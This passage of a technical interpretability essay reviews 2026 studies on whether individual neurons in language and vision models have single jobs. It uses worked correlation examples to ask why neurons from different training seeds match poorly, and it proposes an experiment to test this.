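Judging the poles separately greatly limits what we can infer about matching from the 90%. A neuron with two clean poles can have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign. That would be superposition, as in Shi, Li and colleagues' example of two features stored in one number. If a second seed pairs the same features differently, both networks can have perfectly clean poles and still match badly. For example, if a neuron in one network outputs $a-b$ and a neuron in the other outputs $a-c$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent features with equal variance, their correlation is only 0.5.

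### Counting only the strong firings

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed up the essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLPs are divided into many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

They first kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts on each token and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from values above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

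Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron's strong firings and which later ones used its output. They grouped similar routes into "modes". A mode is a computational role rather than a subject, so two texts on different topics belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same work in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

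They also tested whether short descriptions of neurons predict the neurons' behavior. AI agents wrote the descriptions, and a judge model using them was 95% accurate at telling passages on which a neuron fires from random text. In a harder test, the judge simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

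The simulation is the best of these tests because it checks how strongly the neuron fires and whether the differences matter to the model. Telling firing passages from random ones is much easier. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000 and the judge misclassifies 5% of both firing and non-firing passages, then in ordinary text it would wrongly flag about 50 passages for every one it flagged correctly.

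### What a neuron writes

A neuron can fire on unrelated texts and still do the same thing each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellows programme, therefore judged neurons by what they add to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a neuron that promotes the word "John" both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. This neuron has a single job if judged by its output, rather than the two unrelated jobs it would have if judged by its inputs.

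Shone and Dunlap interpreted the output vectors with a tool called the J-lens and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Because a neuron always writes along the same vector, one whose vector mixed cats and cars would add some of both whenever it fired. The test therefore checks fairly directly for mixing in the output, but it doesn't rule out mixing in the input or unrelated jobs for positive and negative activations.

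They also looked at facts, which seem to be spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be distributed even if every neuron that contributes to it is easy to interpret.

The "John" neuron also raises a problem for matching. A network trained from another seed might have a neuron that promotes "John" for a different set of facts. The two neurons would do the same job by this criterion, but their activations might barely correlate. Nearly all the matching in the earlier experiments relies on activations, so it would miss such a pair.

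### Circuits made of neurons

Interpretability researchers often trace circuits, the small sets of units that produce a particular behaviour. Most had used SAE latents for this, in the belief that circuits of neurons would be too large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two on Llama 3.1 8B with a grammar task. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. They ranked units by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest-ranked ones and set all the others to their average activation. The score is

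$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, measured with the whole model ($M$), with only the circuit ($C$), or with every unit set to its average ($\varnothing$). If the preference is 6 in the whole model, 1 with nothing left and 5.5 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. A good circuit must also destroy the preference when it is the part removed.

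About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, roughly the same number as with SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring the MLP's output to the residual stream, which has no privileged axes, instead of its hidden neurons. Using the hidden neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAE latents.

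Arora and colleagues don't require a neuron to have one job. A neuron in the grammar circuit could do something unrelated in another circuit, and the grammar task wouldn't reveal it. Small circuits show that the model's work on one task is concentrated in a few neurons, but those neurons could still be polysemantic.

A second experiment comes closer to testing individual neurons. The model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, so it has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues started with 257 neurons that had large effects and picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

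The six groups match groups that other researchers had found in a different model by using learned features. This match is the closest that any of these experiments comes to comparing networks, but it is weak evidence that the groups recur, because researchers who already knew the earlier groups chose the 23 neurons by hand.

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings with superposition. Linsefors expects features to overlap in the residual stream, where compression is needed more, but not in the MLP's hidden neurons. Overlap in both places would create too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. If that is right, superposition could still explain the poor matching that de Varda and colleagues measured in the residual stream, but not poor matching between hidden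 neurons.

### More neurons for every token

The first critics questioned how far the measurements generalise. Tigges and colleagues had measured sparsity in one model. In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured it in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The reply measured sparsity by the number of neurons each model needs on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

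In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed still rose steeply, because the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
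| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These numbers are consistent with the claim that each neuron has one job, but they limit how useful the claim is for understanding a model, because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for every token. They also suggest that 7.8% is unusually low. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that is active on every token. Their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when that expert is counted. inneratom-ai found that ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%, which is still well below the share for any size of Gemma 3 between the two extremes that the reply reports.

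Neurons in experts seem very selective, but each receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from the sorting. This result may not apply to the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Where it does apply, a model trained from a second seed could sort its tokens differently, and a neuron's nearest counterpart might then be in an expert that rarely receives the same text.

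testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objected that results like those of Tigges and colleagues depend on the texts used to obtain them. A description is most useful if it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. The post proposes tests on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt itself. A neuron might have one job on ordinary text and another on these. The objection applies to matching too: Kapoor and colleagues found that two seeds of an image classifier became less alike in their deeper layers when the test pictures were altered.

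### What people see in neurons

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested whether neurons have one job by collecting 16,835 responses from 481 participants. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine for contrast, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first set. The choice is easy if the images in the first set share an obvious pattern, but close to a guess if they show several unrelated things.

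Colin and colleagues sampled 80 neurons from each of two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. Some participants judged neurons, and others judged elements of a learned dictionary. The dictionary was built with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each activation pattern by adding together a few recurring patterns, never subtracting any. People did consistently better with dictionary elements than with neurons, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers.

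They also measured how closely the dictionary elements line up with neurons. For an element with weights $d$ on a layer's $p$ neurons, the score is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p}-\|d\|_1/\|d\|_2}{\sqrt{p}-1}$$

where $\|d\|_1$ is the sum of the weights and $\|d\|_2$ the square root of the sum of their squares. An element that uses one neuron scores 1, and one spread evenly over all of them scores 0. In a layer of 100 neurons, an element spread evenly over 25 would score 0.56. Elements lined up with neurons less well in ResNet50 than in VGG16. Judged by neurons alone, ResNet50 didn't appear more interpretable than VGG16, but judged by dictionary elements it did.

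Low alignment is consistent with superposition, but a rotated layer with no superposition would give the same result. The published abstract rightly says only that ResNet50's representations are potentially more superposed.

This is the best evidence against clean neurons, but it doesn't directly contradict Cammarata. Cammarata attributes the messy neurons in InceptionV1 to weaknesses of old designs, and ResNet50 and VGG16 are about ten years old. The studies also use different criteria for what counts as one job. The V-shape neuron's set of fox faces, flames and car fronts would probably confuse the participants, so the neuron would count as incoherent in their study but clean in Cammarata's. Cammarata's criterion is more relevant to matching neurons across networks, because a neuron could recur across all seeds even if people can't see what its top-activating images have in common.

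### Clean neurons that still don't match

None of these results comes from matching neurons between seeds. Cammarata compared the legibility of networks of different sizes, and inneratom-ai counted neurons in 23 models without pairing them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares neurons between two networks, but one is a finetuned version of the other. Finetuning starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron keeps its position and its counterpart is known in advance.

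If most neurons respond only to related things, the packing of unrelated things into one neuron can't be the main reason neurons fail to match across networks. Grouping related things leaves less to chance than the arbitrary packings in the toy networks did, but it still leaves some, because there can be many sensible ways to divide a subject.

Cammarata's car neurons provide an example. Suppose that 5% of photographs show a car, and that there are four equally common kinds: taxis, vans, sports cars and saloons. Network A has one neuron that outputs 1 for any car and 0 otherwise. Network B has four neurons, one for each kind. All five neurons are perfectly clean. If a share $p$ of photographs show cars and there are $k$ kinds, the correlation between the general neuron and any specific one is

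$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{k-p}}$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $k = 4$, $r$ is 0.49, just below the threshold of 0.5 that Li and colleagues used for the AlexNets. When cars are rare, $r$ is close to $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is also the correlation between a neuron with a single feature and one that mixes $k$ unrelated features equally. We therefore can't tell from a low correlation whether the other network has mixed its features or only divided them more finely.

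A linear map can predict network A's car neuron perfectly from network B's four neurons, because their sum is exactly that neuron. In the other direction, A's car neuron explains only 24% of the variance of each of B's four, because it can't distinguish a taxi from a van.

Two networks might also use equally narrow neurons but divide cars into different categories. Suppose network C has one neuron each for cars seen from the front, back, left and right, and each kind of car appears equally often from each side.

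| Neuron to predict | Neurons in the other network | Best single correlation | Explained by linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any car (A) | Four kinds (B) | 0.49 | 100% |
| One kind (B) | Any car (A) | 0.49 | 24% |
| One kind (B) | Four views (C) | 0.24 | 24% |

Networks from different seeds have the same number of neurons, so a network that divides cars finely must divide something else more coarsely. Suppose the example also includes four breeds of dog, and that dogs are as common as cars and independent of them. Network A has one neuron for cars and four for dog breeds, while network B has four for kinds of car and one for dogs. One-to-one matching can pair each general neuron with one of its specific counterparts, but it must then pair three dog breeds with three kinds of car. The average correlation is 0.20 with one-to-one matching and 0.49 with semi-matching, and a linear map explains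 39% of the variance in either direction. Every neuron represents a single category, yet these scores look much like evidence of different features or unrelated packings. The asymmetry appears only when one looks at neurons separately, because the general ones are perfectly predictable from the other network and the specific ones are not.

Sparse autoencoders wouldn't solve this problem. If network A's layer doesn't distinguish taxis from vans, no dictionary trained on that layer can have a latent for taxis. A real classifier may still represent the distinction in another form, such as a car neuron and a neuron for yellow things. Dictionaries of different sizes might then have a "taxi" latent for one network and separate "car" and "yellow" latents for the other, as with the blue squares of Leask and colleagues.

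Offshoots lower the correlation in another way. Suppose two seeds both have a neuron for "iy". In one seed, that neuron also responds to "do it yourself". In the other, the phrase is an offshoot of a neuron for home repairs, and the "iy" neuron has a different offshoot. If the shared main job accounts for a fraction $m$ of each neuron's variance and the offshoots are unrelated, the two "iy" neurons correlate at $m$. When offshoots account for 20% of the variance, the correlation is 0.8, which is still a good match.

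Small offshoots therefore can't explain why the measured matches are so weak. The median neuron in the one-layer transformers of Bricken and colleagues had a correlation of 0.46 with its best counterpart. For offshoots alone to lower the correlation that far, they would have to account for 54% of a typical neuron's variance, and it would be odd to call the remaining 46% its main job. Weak activations might explain part of the shortfall, because they can contribute a lot of variance while having little effect on the model, and an ordinary correlation counts them in full.

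### Would seeds divide the same territory differently?

The evidence that neurons become coarser or finer comes from networks of different sizes. Two networks that differ only in seed are the same size, so their neurons should be equally fine on average, and the training data may determine which concepts get the finer neurons. ImageNet contains far more dogs than cars, and 高 notes that InceptionV1 has more dog neurons than car neurons. Any seed would probably divide dogs finely and cars coarsely, so the example in which one seed does this and another does the reverse would be rare.

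Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. If each seed randomly produced either one general neuron or four specific ones, a general neuron would have a nearly perfect partner in some models and a partner correlated at around 0.5 in the others. But for a typical neuron, the highest and lowest correlations with the other four models differed by only 0.05. So different seeds don't seem to produce just a few standard divisions. There could still be so many possible divisions that two runs rarely produce the same one, but the small spread is just as compatible with unrelated packings.

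### Matching the clean neurons

One experiment could join the two lines of research by training the same network from several seeds, judging which neurons have one job, and checking whether those neurons match across seeds better than the rest. Cammarata's improved version of InceptionV1 would suit this, because nearly all the neurons in its last layer are supposed to be legible and it is small enough to train many times. Running the experiment on a language model with gated neurons would test the claim that started the dispute.

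Researchers would have to label each network without seeing the labels or activations of the others, and keep a description only if it predicts activations on new inputs. In a language model, they should then match each neuron's positive and negative poles separately instead of matching whole neurons. Reversing the signs of both $u$ and $w$ leaves the network's function unchanged, so a positive pole in one seed may correspond to a negative pole in another. They should compute correlations with all activations and again with only the strong ones, and compare both results with the scores for rotated layers and untrained networks. To catch cases like the "John" neuron, they could also compare how the neurons affect next-token probabilities.

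Clean neurons that lack a good partner also need to be tested by predicting them from a few neurons in the other seed, because the result depends on which explanation is correct.

| Reason for most mismatches | Clean neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated packings | match one-to-one | match poorly |
| Coarser or finer division | general ones predictable from a few specific ones, but not the reverse | no clear prediction |
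| Division along other lines, or different features | poorly predictable in both directions | no clear prediction |

The share of clean neurons matters as much as how well they match. If 90% of neurons are clean and they match well, most neurons should have a counterpart in every seed, unlike in GPT-2, where Gurnee and colleagues found close counterparts for only a few per cent. If 90% are clean but most of them don't match, superposition can explain at most a small part of the mismatch.

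inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the figure of 90%. Labels for one model wouldn't be enough for this experiment, but the same procedure could be run on two seeds. One could then take the description of a neuron in one seed and use it to simulate the activations of its partner in the other, with the method of Tigges and colleagues. Suppose that the description predicts both neurons equally well, although the neurons themselves correlate weakly. It must then be too coarse to tell the two jobs apart, and a neuron that seemed to have one job may only have had a vague label.
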